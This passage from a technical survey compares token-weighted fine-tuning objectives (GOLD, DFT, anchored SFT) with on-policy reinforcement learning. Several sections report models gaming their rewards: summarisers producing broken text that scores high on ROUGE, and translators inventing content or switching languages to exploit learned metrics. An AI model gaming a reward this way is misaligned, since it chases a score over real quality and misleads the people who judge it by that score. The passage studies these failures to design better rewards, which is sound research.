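| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
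| 0.4 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.0036 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

MLE pushes hardest on the token the model least expected. GOLD nearly ignores that token and pushes hardest on the one in the middle.

When the return is constant, these weights make GOLD maximise the sum of the reference tokens' probabilities, since $p\,\nabla \log p = \nabla p$, whereas MLE maximises the sum of their log-probabilities. Raising the third token's probability from 0.01 to 0.02 adds 0.01 to GOLD's sum and 0.69 to the log-likelihood. Raising the second token's from 0.4 to 0.5 adds 0.1 and 0.22 respectively. GOLD therefore does little to raise the probability of reference tokens that the model still considers unlikely. Expected reward and log-likelihood differ in the same way on hard problems, but the difference here is much milder, because the probability of one token is rarely as small as that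 of a whole text.

The two objectives also have different optima. If 60% of writers continue "the cat" with "sat" and 40% with "lay", the MLE optimum gives "sat" a probability of 0.6, while the expected value of GOLD's sum is highest when "sat" has a probability of 1.

### Rewards and floors

Pang and He tried three rewards. GOLD-δ gives 1 to a complete reference and 0 to any other text, so every token in a reference has a return of 1, as in the example. The other two account for references that may be unusual, with rare words or complicated syntax. They use a model trained with MLE to estimate how likely a person would be to write each token. In GOLD-p the reward is the logarithm of this model's probability, and in GOLD-s it is the probability itself.

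An MLE model would be a very poor reward for on-policy RL. Earlier work on translation had found that such a model's most probable output can be an empty string. GOLD avoids this problem because it scores only reference texts.

The return adds up the rewards for the current token and the next five, and GOLD-p subtracts a baseline of −60. With the probability floor of 0.01 used in the large-model experiments, the six-token return ranges from about 32 to 60, so GOLD-p hardly distinguishes a typical passage from a strange one. In GOLD-s, which has a floor of 0.1 and no baseline, the return ranges from 0.6 to 6. These floors also keep the return from becoming negative, so GOLD never trains the model to lower a reference token's probability.

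GOLD separately sets a floor on the importance weights, between 0.1 and 0.2 depending on the task. A floor of 0.1 gives the third token in the example ten times as much weight as it would otherwise get. This adds another bias, but it moves GOLD back towards MLE and preserves some learning from unexpected words. The weights come from a copy of the model that is updated to match the current one at most once every 1,000 steps. Most importantly, GOLD starts from a model that MLE has already trained on the task, so it seldom has to teach words from scratch.

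### What GOLD achieved

The main experiments used BART, a general pre-trained model with 406 million parameters, to write questions answered by a given phrase in a passage and to summarise news articles from CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. The XSum summaries reuse little of the article's wording. The translation model was an ordinary Transformer without general pre-training.

| Task | Metric | MLE | GOLD-s | Perplexity, MLE | Perplexity, GOLD-s |
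|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question generation | BLEU | 20.68 | 21.98 | 5.96 | 7.67 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | ROUGE-2 | 21.28 | 22.09 | 5.41 | 9.60 |
| XSum | ROUGE-2 | 22.08 | 22.58 | 5.07 | 6.85 |
| German to English | BLEU | 34.64 | 35.45 | 5.31 | 6.90 |

GOLD generates text that resembles the references more than MLE's output does, but it assigns the references less probability. The weights in its loss cause both effects. Pang and He examined the loss on each token in smaller networks and found that GOLD has more tokens than MLE with a loss near zero, but also more with a very large loss. The few very large losses dominate perplexity. They do little harm to the output because the model can generate a good question without using the words to which it assigns very low probability.

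Human raters compared 200 pairs of outputs for each BART task. They preferred GOLD to MLE by 38.0% to 28.5% on question generation, 37.5% to 24.5% on CNN/Daily Mail and 35.0% to 21.5% on XSum, and rated the remaining pairs as ties. The lead on question generation, 76 wins to 57, could be due to chance. For summaries, raters judged how close each output was in meaning to the reference. They did not see the article, so they could not check whether a summary was accurate.

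GOLD also makes the model's performance depend less on the decoding method. When small question-generation networks chose the most probable token at each step, the one trained with GOLD scored 1.9 BLEU higher on the validation set than the one trained with MLE. When they sampled from the top 20 tokens instead, the gap grew to 5.3 BLEU, because MLE's score fell to 10.1 and GOLD's only to 15.4.

The exposure bias test described earlier, in which raters scored 736 generated questions of different lengths, used the same kind of network. Ratings for the MLE model fell after 14 words, but those for GOLD stayed fairly level. Pang and He attribute this to training on the model's own prefixes, but with the per-token weight, GOLD still trains on human prefixes. A more likely explanation is that a model that keeps to safe words makes fewer mistakes, so it less often encounters the unfamiliar prefixes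 where mistakes multiply.

GOLD reduces the variety of outputs for a single prompt, so Pang and He expect it to do badly when users want many different outputs, as in creative writing, and to give stock replies in open-ended conversation. They found little loss of variety across different inputs. On XSum, the GOLD summaries contained 18,846 distinct words, compared with 19,071 in the MLE summaries and 23,674 in the references.

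### GOLD against on-policy RL

Pang and He also tested whether policy gradient on the metric itself would do as well.

| Training | Question generation, BLEU | CNN/Daily Mail, ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| MLE | 14.23 | 17.10 |
| MLE, then policy gradient | 14.55 | 17.35 |
| GOLD-δ | 14.96 | 17.16 |
| GOLD-s | 16.10 | 17.81 |
| GOLD, then policy gradient | 16.38 | 18.14 |

GOLD-s beat policy gradient on BLEU and ROUGE-2 without using either as a reward. Adding policy gradient training raised the scores of MLE models by about 0.3 points on both tasks, and those of GOLD models by about the same amount. The researchers made the comparison carefully, trying several baselines as well as MIXER with a learned baseline, which reached 14.71 BLEU on question generation. They had to alternate policy gradient updates with MLE updates because training was otherwise very unstable.

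The weights alone explain only part of GOLD's lead. GOLD-δ, which uses the weights but treats all references as equally good, gained 0.7 points of the 1.9-point lead on questions and almost none on summaries, where policy gradient did better.

This comparison is only indirect evidence about pre-trained models. The two networks had 10 and 20 million parameters and no general pre-training, and with BART the paper compares GOLD only with MLE. The comparison does show that the gain from on-policy RL can be small even when much more improvement is possible, since policy gradient gained 0.3 points and another method gained 1.9.

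### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, August 2025) introduced Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which is GOLD-δ without the floors. DFT multiplies the SFT loss on each token by the token's current probability and treats that probability as a constant when computing the gradient. DFT starts directly from a pre-trained base model, whereas GOLD-δ starts from one that has finished SFT.

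Wu and colleagues reached the same result by starting from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They write the SFT gradient as a policy gradient with a reward for matching the reference, divided by the reference's probability, and argue that this division makes the gradient excessively large for improbable tokens. This overstates the danger, because the SFT update to the reference token's logit is $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so it never exceeds 1. Their method, DFT, changes which tokens dominate the update.

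They trained five models on 100,000 maths problems with worked solutions. The table shows average accuracy on five maths benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |

These gains are very large for one changed line of code, but the evaluation of DFT probably overstates its benefit. It sampled answers at a temperature of 1, drawing tokens in proportion to the model's raw probabilities, and one bad token can spoil a solution that runs to hundreds. GOLD's advantage over MLE was also much larger under sampling than under greedy decoding, so part of DFT's gain may come from sharpening the distribution, which a lower temperature would do without changing the training.

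The weight works only when applied to each token separately. When Wu and colleagues used the probability of the whole solution instead, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 15.8, slightly below its score before training. With the geometric mean of the token probabilities, it scored 17.2. The full product in the GOLD derivation has the same problem. It falls to 0.0036 after three tokens, and after a few hundred it is usually too small for the model to learn from.

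One experiment compared DFT with on-policy RL. The 1.5-billion-parameter model generated four answers to each of 100,000 questions, and the researchers kept the roughly 140,000 correct ones. DFT on these answers scored 35.4, ahead of GRPO at 32.0 and PPO at 28.7, while plain SFT on correct answers sampled the same way scored 24.0. GRPO used only four samples per question and might have closed the gap with more.

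The result was reversed on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine. SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. If the model doesn't know a fact, the tokens that state it have a low probability, and DFT gives such tokens little weight in training.

### Strong and weak base models

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, a study first released in October 2025, turned this observation into a rule about when each objective works. They place SFT and DFT in a family of losses

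$$f^\alpha(p) = \frac{1 - p^\alpha}{\alpha}$$

where $p$ is the probability of a reference token. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, this becomes $-\log p$, the MLE loss. At $\alpha = 1$ it is $1-p$, which has the same gradient as DFT. The push on the reference token's logit is $p^\alpha(1-p)$, so a larger $\alpha$ means less attention to surprising tokens.

They estimated roughly how well pre-training had prepared a base model for a task from the average probability the model gives to the tokens of the training data. This was 0.81 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths solutions and about 0.5 on medical reasoning. It was only about 0.01 on puzzles in which letters are drawn with keyboard characters, a format that was rare in the base models' pre-training data. The table shows average accuracy for maths and medicine, and the share of exact matches for the puzzles.

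| Task | Model | MLE, $-\log p$ | Probability, $-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Maths | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Medical reasoning | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Medical reasoning | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 33.6 | 33.8 |
| Letter puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.2 | 0.0 |
| Letter puzzles | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.3 | 0.0 |

The three tasks differ in many ways besides familiarity, so on their own they can't establish the rule. A better test held the data fixed and varied the model. When Qwen2.5 models were trained on general instructions, MLE worked better for the smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, but $-p$ improved relative to MLE as model size increased to 14 billion. On maths, too, the advantage of $-p$ grew between 3 and 32 billion parameters.

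Li and colleagues also found that the harm from MLE on maths comes mainly from low-probability tokens. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, plain MLE on only the tokens with a probability of at least 0.2 scored 38.2, better than $-p$. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, most of the harm came from the least probable tenth of the tokens. Leaving out low-probability tokens is evidently enough, without extra emphasis on confident ones.

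This is compatible with the results for MaxRL, which improved on ordinary RL by giving more weight to problems that the model rarely solves. An answer that passes a program's check is a success, however rarely the model produces one. A low-probability token in a reference may be a necessary step, but it may also be just a different phrasing of what the model would have written. *InfoSFT* (2026), which also treats SFT and DFT as members of one family, points out that the aim is to fit the whole range of texts an expert could have written, and the reference is one draw from that range. For a model that already does maths well, most of the unlikely tokens in a worked solution are probably matters of style, whereas in the letter puzzles they are all things the model needs to learn.

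The paper's theory supports the rule at the very start of training. It assumes that a weak model spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary and that a strong one usually gives the true token and the training token a combined probability of at least 0.55. Under these assumptions, the $-p$ objective reduces the error faster than MLE for the strong model, while MLE is faster for the weak one. Li and colleagues suggest measuring the average token probability before choosing a loss, though a model can be confidently wrong.

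These results help show where the claim about pre-trained models applies. T5 was at the weak end for NarrativeQA, where RL learned nothing and SFT learned a great deal. An objective like DFT's would probably have struggled there too, because it also scales updates by probability. GOLD avoids this problem because it starts from a model that MLE has already moved towards the strong end.

### Drift and anchoring

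DFT's weights depend on the model in training, which creates a feedback loop. Tokens that the model favours get more weight, and more weight makes the model favour them more. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning*, work out where this leads. Suppose training proceeds in rounds, with the weights fixed during each round and the model fitting its weighted data perfectly. Each round then multiplies the model's distribution by the distribution of the data:

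$$p_{k+1}(v) \propto p_k(v)\, p_{\text{data}}(v)$$

If 60% of references have "sat" and 40% have "lay", the ratio of the model's probability of "sat" to that of "lay" grows by a factor of 1.5 per round. From an even start, the ratio is 58 to 1 after ten rounds, and in the limit the model always writes "sat". Real training doesn't fit each round perfectly, but Hu and colleagues found that DFT sharpened the distribution quickly and moved it further from the base model than SFT did.

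If the weights come from a frozen model instead, the target is fixed and proportional to the data distribution times the frozen model's distribution. If the frozen model gives "sat" 20% and "lay" 80%, the target for "sat" is 27%. Hu and colleagues freeze the initial model and condition it on the correct final answer when computing the weights, which favours tokens that lead towards that answer. They report better results than SFT and the other weighting methods in their main maths and coding tests.

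Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, keep DFT's moving weights and add a KL penalty to limit the drift. The usual KL penalty in RL is averaged over the current model's distribution, but theirs is averaged over the base model's, so it mainly penalises lowering the probability of tokens that were likely under the base model. They also prove that DFT maximises a tighter lower bound on expected reward than SFT does, as long as the references differ in probability, but that the bound loosens as the model drifts.

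| Task and model | Training examples | Base | SFT | DFT | Anchored SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, LLaMA-2-7B | 10,000 | 31.4 | 33.4 | 29.2 | 42.0 |
| Medical questions, LLaMA-2-7B | 100,000 | 31.4 | 35.7 | 38.1 | 40.0 |
| Maths, Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 12.6 | 16.7 | 27.8 | 28.8 |
| Maths, Qwen2.5-7B | 30,000 | 12.6 | 19.9 | 27.7 | 27.2 |
| Maths, Qwen2.5-7B | 100,000 | 12.6 | 19.2 | 26.0 | 30.5 |
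| Code, LLaMA-2-7B | 10,000 | 20.3 | 26.4 | 19.8 | 27.0 |

After DFT on 10,000 examples, LLaMA-2 scored lower than the base model on medical questions and code, where its prior knowledge is weak. Adding the anchor raised both scores above the base model's. The anchor made less difference on maths, where the base model is stronger. The size of the medical drop is uncertain because the paper reports DFT's average as both 29.2 and 26.0 for what seems to be the same experiment.

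Zhu and colleagues also ran on-policy RL on the medical task. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, scored 42.3, about the same as Anchored SFT, but took 21.6 hours to train, compared with 0.65 hours for Anchored SFT. GRPO took 51 hours and scored only 32.5. A warm start with ordinary SFT lowered DAPO's score to 40.2, while one with Anchored SFT raised it to 44.1. These are single results on three related benchmarks, but they suggest that the effect of a warm start depends both on how well the model performs after it and on how far it moves the model from its base.

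### What a positive weight cannot do

Li, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that a non-negative weight on a reference token can scale the token's update or remove it, but can't reverse it. The direct effect of any positive weight is to raise the reference token's logit and lower the others. On-policy RL can also lower the probability of a sample, which it does when the sample scores below the baseline. Negative updates of this kind made a large difference in Kiegeland and Kreutzer's translation experiments.

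*One-Token Rollout* (2025) adds negative updates without generating whole texts. At each position in the reference, the model samples several candidates for the next token. The share of samples that match the reference token estimates its probability, so rewarding only the matches reproduces DFT. The method can also penalise the samples that don't match, which gives the model feedback on its own wrong choices, but only after human-written prefixes.

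Li, He and colleagues instead correct the model after SFT. Their method, SCALE, freezes the change SFT made to the parameters and learns how strongly to apply it in each part of the network and at each token. The strength can be negative, which reverses the change, or greater than 1, which exaggerates it. SCALE learns these strengths by making the model's predictions more certain, without checking whether they are right. It scored 43.6 on maths with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but this figure is too optimistic because the researchers tried 42 ranges for the strength and reported the one that did best on the test benchmarks.

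Their comparison of existing methods is more useful because a different group invented DFT. On the same five maths benchmarks, training only a small set of added parameters, SFT scored 21.9 and DFT 37.5 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With Qwen3-4B-Base, SFT lowered the score from 22.0 to 20.0, while DFT raised it to 34.7. On code, DFT beat SFT with one of the three models and lost to it with the other two. With Qwen3-4B-Base, SFT averaged 45.7, while DFT averaged 40.0, barely above the base model's 39.7.

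### Mixing demonstrations into on-policy training

Many methods from 2025 and 2026 train on both demonstrations and the model's own samples. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces LUFFY, a version of GRPO in which each group contains seven rollouts and one demonstration, a correct solution by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. If all seven rollouts fail, the average reward is 1/8, so the demonstration gets an advantage of 7/8 and the failures get −1/8 each. Plain GRPO would make no update in this case. The demonstration's advantage shrinks as more rollouts succeed, and if all seven succeed, every advantage is zero and the demonstration has no effect.

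Yan and colleagues set the denominator of LUFFY's importance weights for the demonstration to 1, as in GOLD, and this had the same effect. The model reinforced the parts of R1's solutions to which it already assigned high probability and ignored the rest, and its entropy collapsed. To correct this, they pass the token probability $p$ through $p/(p + 0.1)$, which changes the weight in the gradient from $p$ to $0.1p/(p+0.1)^2$. For tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.01, the weights become 0.09, 0.16 and 0.08, which are nearly as even as MLE's but about a tenth of the size.

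With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LUFFY scored an average of 6.4 points higher than earlier RLVR methods across six maths benchmarks. It also trained LLaMA-3.1-8B on problems where on-policy RL made no progress. Some of this advantage must come from the data, since ordinary RLVR does not train on R1's solutions.

Other methods limit how much of the demonstration the model gets. *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lets a stronger model influence the rollout mainly at tokens where the model in training is uncertain, on the grounds that most tokens in an expert's solution have little effect on the reasoning. *MOER* (2026) starts rollouts with the opening of an expert solution and shortens this opening as training proceeds. If the model's continuation is wrong, the full expert solution replaces it. On-policy tokens get a GRPO loss, while the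 expert's tokens, in both the opening and the replacement, get an SFT loss that limits how far one update can move the model. In its maths and general reasoning tests, *MOER* had higher average scores than the basic methods and the other mixed methods.

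## What overlap metrics leave out

GRUE's raters sometimes preferred a model trained with SFT alone to a PPO-trained model with higher metric scores. Small gradients, noisy estimates and poor exploration can explain why RL fails to raise a score, but they don't explain this preference, which arises because BLEU and ROUGE measure only part of what makes a text good.

### How a broken sentence outscores a good one

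Suppose the reference summary of a news story is "The company cut 200 jobs after profits fell". The table shows how three possible outputs score against it, ignoring capitals and punctuation.

| Output | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling earnings led the firm to lay off 200 workers | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| The company added 200 jobs after profits fell | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| The company cut 200 jobs after profits the | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

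The first output is a good summary, but it shares only "the" and "200" with the reference. The second reverses the meaning, and the third isn't a sentence. A word that differs from the reference lowers ROUGE-1 by the same amount whether it is a synonym or makes the summary false. Using several references gives some credit to more paraphrases, but many training sets have only one reference per input.

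The flaws in overlap metrics do less harm when researchers only use the metrics to compare systems trained to imitate human writing, since those systems rarely produce scrambled phrases like "after profits the". RL reinforces any output that scores well, so it can lead a model to produce such phrases.

The text with the highest expected score can be bad. A model has to generate a summary without access to the reference's wording. Suppose half of all writers would put "the company cut 200 jobs" and the other half "the firm laid off 200 workers". On ROUGE-1 F1, which combines precision and recall, either sentence averages 0.68, while the jumble "the company cut 200 jobs firm laid off workers" averages 0.76. On ROUGE-2 F1, the proper sentences score only slightly higher than the jumble, 0.50 to 0.49.

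### What MLE takes from its references

With the same two references, MLE would give each reference a probability of one half and the jumble zero. MLE never scores text the model generates, so the model can't gain anything by exploiting a metric.

MLE doesn't give paraphrases more credit than overlap metrics do, however, since each training example rewards only the reference's wording. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) points out that ROUGE at least allows some reordering, which the MLE loss does not. A model trained with MLE learns about paraphrases only because different references express similar content in different words.

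A model trained with MLE does inherit the quality of its references. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, note that the loss does not distinguish an invented fact from a choice between synonyms, and that it trains the model to imitate bad references along with good ones. They found many bad references in CNN/Daily Mail. On a scale of 1 to 7, their raters gave the reference summaries 5.54 and the first three sentences of the article 6.23. Length accounted for much of the gap, but the opening sentences still scored 5.68 after an adjustment for length.

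The researchers then read 143 of these comparisons. In 20 of them, raters had scored the opening sentences at least 3 points above the reference. Thirteen of those 20 references left out a key point, and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article. The references are "highlights" from the news sites, often written for someone who has already read the headline. A model trained on them with MLE learns to leave out the main point and make things up. RL on ROUGE has the same problem, because ROUGE compares outputs with the same references.

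### Google's translation system

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes this problem in a large recurrent translation model. The researchers trained the model with MLE until it stopped improving, then with RL plus a small MLE term. BLEU works poorly on single sentences, so they used a reward called GLEU, which pools all sequences of one to four words and takes the lower of precision and recall. The earlier example "the cat lay on the mat" has a BLEU of zero but a GLEU of 0.5, because 9 of its 18 sequences match.

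RL raised BLEU from 38.95 to 39.92 on English to French and left it almost unchanged on English to German (24.67 before, 24.60 after). Part of the French gain could be achieved without RL by adjusting beam search to avoid short or incomplete translations, which raised BLEU on the development set from 30.3 to 31.4. After RL, similar adjustments raised it only from 32.0 to 32.2. RL's advantage was therefore 1.7 points with plain beam search and 0.8 with adjusted beam search.

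The human evaluation used an ensemble of eight models. RL raised the ensemble's BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16, but its average human rating, on a scale of 0 to 6, went from 4.46 to 4.44. The researchers suggested three reasons: raters scored only 500 sentences, the BLEU gain was small, and BLEU may not match what people value.

The first two reasons deserve some weight. Google's comparison also included an older phrase-based system, which had a BLEU of 37.0 and a rating of 3.87. The MLE model scored 3.35 BLEU points and 0.59 rating points higher. At the same rate, RL's gain of 0.81 BLEU would raise the rating by about 0.14, which a test on 500 sentences might not reliably detect. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a small improvement from none. Because of this doubt, Google left RL out of its experiments on production data.

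### Summaries trained on ROUGE

Paulus and colleagues provide a much clearer case. They trained a recurrent summarisation network with MLE, then continued with RL alone or with a mixture of RL and MLE. The reward was ROUGE-L, which measures the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. For 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles, five people rated each summary on a scale from 1 to 10.

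| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| MLE, then RL | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| MLE, then RL and MLE mixed | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L was by far the least readable. One of its summaries, about a Formula 1 race, ended "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." and still scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.6 for the MLE model's summary of the same article. Words like "in" and "and" are likely to match because most references contain them. The researchers also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, but the summaries then almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

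Mixing in MLE repaired the damage and kept just over half of the ROUGE-1 gain. The MLE loss had a weight of only 0.0016, but this understates its influence because the two losses are on different scales. ROUGE seems to be a usable reward as long as something else keeps the text fluent. With a pre-trained model, a KL penalty towards a supervised checkpoint can keep it fluent, but a penalty towards a model that can't do the task is not enough, as the copying on CommonGen showed.

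### Rewards learned from human preferences

A more radical solution is to replace ROUGE with a reward model trained on human preferences. When Ziegler and colleagues did this, raters preferred a summariser that did not have the highest ROUGE score. On CNN/Daily Mail, the average over three versions of ROUGE was 31.1 for the supervised model, 28.7 for the model trained only with RL on preferences, and 31.6 for the model trained with supervised fine-tuning followed by RL. Yet raters chose the RL-only model over the supervised model for 80% of articles, and over the combined model for 74%.

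The RL model copied whole sentences 98% of the time, which may have influenced the raters but also kept its summaries accurate. In a check of 30 summaries from each model, 29 were accurate for the RL-only model, 19 for the supervised model and 20 for the model that combined both methods.

Stiennon and colleagues supervised their raters more closely and used larger models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. They started from a supervised checkpoint and ran PPO on the learned reward, with a KL penalty. People preferred the smaller RL model's summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. At 6.7 billion parameters, longer summaries explained about a third of the preference gap between the RL and supervised models.

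With greedy decoding, the RL models scored slightly lower on ROUGE than the supervised ones, so a paper that reported only ROUGE would have counted RL as a failure. ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It matched raters' preferences on about 57% of pairs written by supervised models but only about 50% of pairs written by the RL model, which is chance level.

In one experiment, researchers sampled up to 2,048 summaries per post from the supervised model and kept the one that scored highest on either ROUGE or a learned reward model. Choosing by ROUGE improved quality less than choosing by the reward model, and quality peaked with fewer samples. Because this method involves no gradient updates, REINFORCE and PPO can't explain ROUGE's worse result.

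Reward models also have flaws. Weakening the KL penalty first improved summaries and then made them worse, until the predicted reward was negatively correlated with human preference. The larger reward model also favoured longer summaries. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the shorter version higher 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time. However, the model scored the original summary above a version that swapped the roles of the people in it 97% of the time, a distinction ROUGE-1 can't make.

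These results don't show that RL beats SFT given equal resources. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours of labelling, and Stiennon and colleagues lacked the resources to put the same effort into writing better summaries for SFT.

### BLEU as a reward for following instructions

*BLEUBERI* reports that BLEU is a good reward for general instructions, although such cases had made it look like a poor one for anything open-ended. The researchers first tested BLEU on 889 prompts for which users of Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots, had chosen between two answers. Using references written by five strong language models, BLEU agreed with the users 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 65.1% for always picking the longer answer.

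They then used BLEU as the reward for GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. Llama was much weaker at following instructions, so they first gave it SFT on a pool of 50,000 examples. They selected 5,000 prompts from the same pool, choosing those where the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU. People wrote a little under half of the pool's reference answers, and language models wrote the rest.

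The table shows average scores on four sets of instructions (MT-Bench, WildBench and two versions of ArenaHard), with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

| Training | Qwen 7B | Qwen 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (for Llama, initial SFT only) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| SFT, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
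| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |

As a reward, BLEU did nearly as well as the reward model on the larger Qwen model and slightly better on Llama. How it compares with SFT depends on how long SFT trains. GRPO took 1,250 steps to go through the data once, while SFT took far fewer. With equal numbers of steps, SFT came out ahead on both Qwen models, by 1.2 and 3.9 points. Although no comparison between such different methods is entirely fair, these results support at most the claim that BLEU is "on par with SFT". They also show that an overlap reward does not necessarily ruin the text.

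The random reward, drawn between 0 and 1 regardless of the answer, raised the larger Qwen model's score by one point and lowered the smaller one's by more than four. The gain therefore came from BLEU rather than from training itself.

Two of the researchers also compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them. One rated the BLEU-trained model's answer better than or equal to that of the model trained on the reward model in 67.5% of pairs, and the other did so in 52.5%. The two agreed only moderately. The BLEU-trained model did better than both the SFT model and the model trained on the reward model on two of three tests of factual accuracy. It also repeated itself less than the one-pass SFT model.

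The average score depended heavily on which prompts were used for training. With 1,000 prompts and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was 45.3 after training on the prompts with the lowest initial BLEU, 40.7 on random prompts, and 33.4 on those with the highest initial BLEU, which is below the untrained model's score. On NarrativeQA, low initial scores had coincided with uniform rewards and no learning. Here, Qwen probably followed the instructions in the low-BLEU prompts in some samples but not in others, so the BLEU rewards varied.

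The result also depended on which references were used. The original references gave the best score, 45.3. Those written by the language models o4-mini, Claude, Llama and DeepSeek gave between 41.2 and 42.9, and those by Gemini gave only 34.6, no real improvement on the untrained model. Gemini's answers averaged about 670 tokens, while the model in training could write at most 512, so their length may explain the low score more than their quality does. Five references combined gave 44.2, slightly below the original references alone.

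*BLEUBERI* attributes its success to stronger base models, good references and better training algorithms. Its experiments tested these to different degrees:

- **References:** The researchers varied these directly, and the results changed by more than 10 points.
- **Base models:** The evidence is indirect. Llama needed SFT before GRPO, whereas SFT before GRPO made the Qwen models worse, but the two families differ in many other ways.
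- **Algorithm:** Every RL run used GRPO, so nothing shows that REINFORCE or PPO would have failed.

The task may have suited BLEU, because a long answer contains names, figures and headings that a good reference is likely to share. In one of the paper's examples, an answer about the world's population in 2000 scored higher on BLEU for including the figure 6.1 and labelling its two languages as the user had asked. BLEU matched human judgments less closely on maths, where correct answers can look very different. Training was also short, at one pass over the data. Longer training might have given the models more opportunity to exploit BLEU, but the paper didn't test this.

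### Exploiting learned translation metrics

Translation researchers have largely moved from BLEU to neural metrics such as COMET, which recognise paraphrases. But a score is weak evidence of quality once a system has optimised that score or a closely related one. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) studies a decoding method that samples many translations and uses a metric to pick the one closest to the others. Systems that used a given metric this way scored higher on it, sometimes by more than a COMET point. In English–Chinese translation, choosing with a neural metric always lowered overlap scores. The study did not involve RL, but the same problem applies there. The COMET gains from xCOMET's token-level rewards, for example, may overstate the improvement in quality.

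Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *RIVAL*, saw RL fall short of SFT for this reason. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to translate informal video subtitles between Chinese and English. Their reward model learned to tell GPT-4o's translations from Qwen's, which it did with 99.5% accuracy. During GRPO the reward kept rising, but the results were worse than those of SFT on the same source texts. The model had begun to translate things nobody had said, and the reward model scored these inventions highly. It had only ever seen the mistakes of the original Qwen model, so it couldn't recognise new ones. (GPT-4o wrote the SFT targets and was also one of the judges, which may have favoured SFT.)

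To fix this, they retrained the reward model on the translator's latest outputs after each round of RL. This was unstable on its own, so they also trained the reward model to predict BLEU, which ties its scores to the wording of a reference translation. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) similarly offers a reward that adds an overlap metric to a neural one. BLEU misses good paraphrases, but a model can't get a high score with text unrelated to the reference.

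Metrics that don't use a reference are the easiest to exploit. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested MetricX, which scores translations from −25 to 0, on an English sentence to be translated into Chinese. A Korean translation scored −2.36, an English rewording −3.08, and a Chinese translation with an invented clause −2.05, all close to perfect. RL on such rewards amplified the flaws, and for some languages the model repeated the source sentence.

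The researchers changed the reward in two ways. A translation in the wrong language now gets the minimum of −25. Any other translation gets its MetricX score plus up to 20 points for how well its words correspond to those of the source, which penalises both omissions and additions. The second change created a new loophole. The model could score well by mixing languages, because a word copied from the source corresponds to it perfectly. The researchers therefore added a detector to remove passages outside the target language before counting the matches. With the full reward, their models outperformed LLaMAX, a strong open multilingual model, across 1,414 translation directions.

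## Conditions under which reinforcement learning does better

Training a reward model on human judgments and then running RL on it usually works better than training the language model on the same judgments directly, by maximum likelihood. This is surprising, even when the reward has no loopholes. A reward model can't hold more information about people's preferences than the judgments do, and the texts that the language model samples during RL add none, because nobody has judged them. Direct training should therefore work at least as well. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) investigates why it usually doesn't.

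### When the two routes are equivalent

The argument applies the data processing inequality, a theorem that no computation on a dataset can add information about the source of the data. Swamy and colleagues need three premises to prove that both routes end at the same model. The reward must come only from the dataset. The reward model and the language model must be able to represent the same set of preferences, which is plausible because developers usually build both from the same network. Each stage of training must also find its exact optimum.

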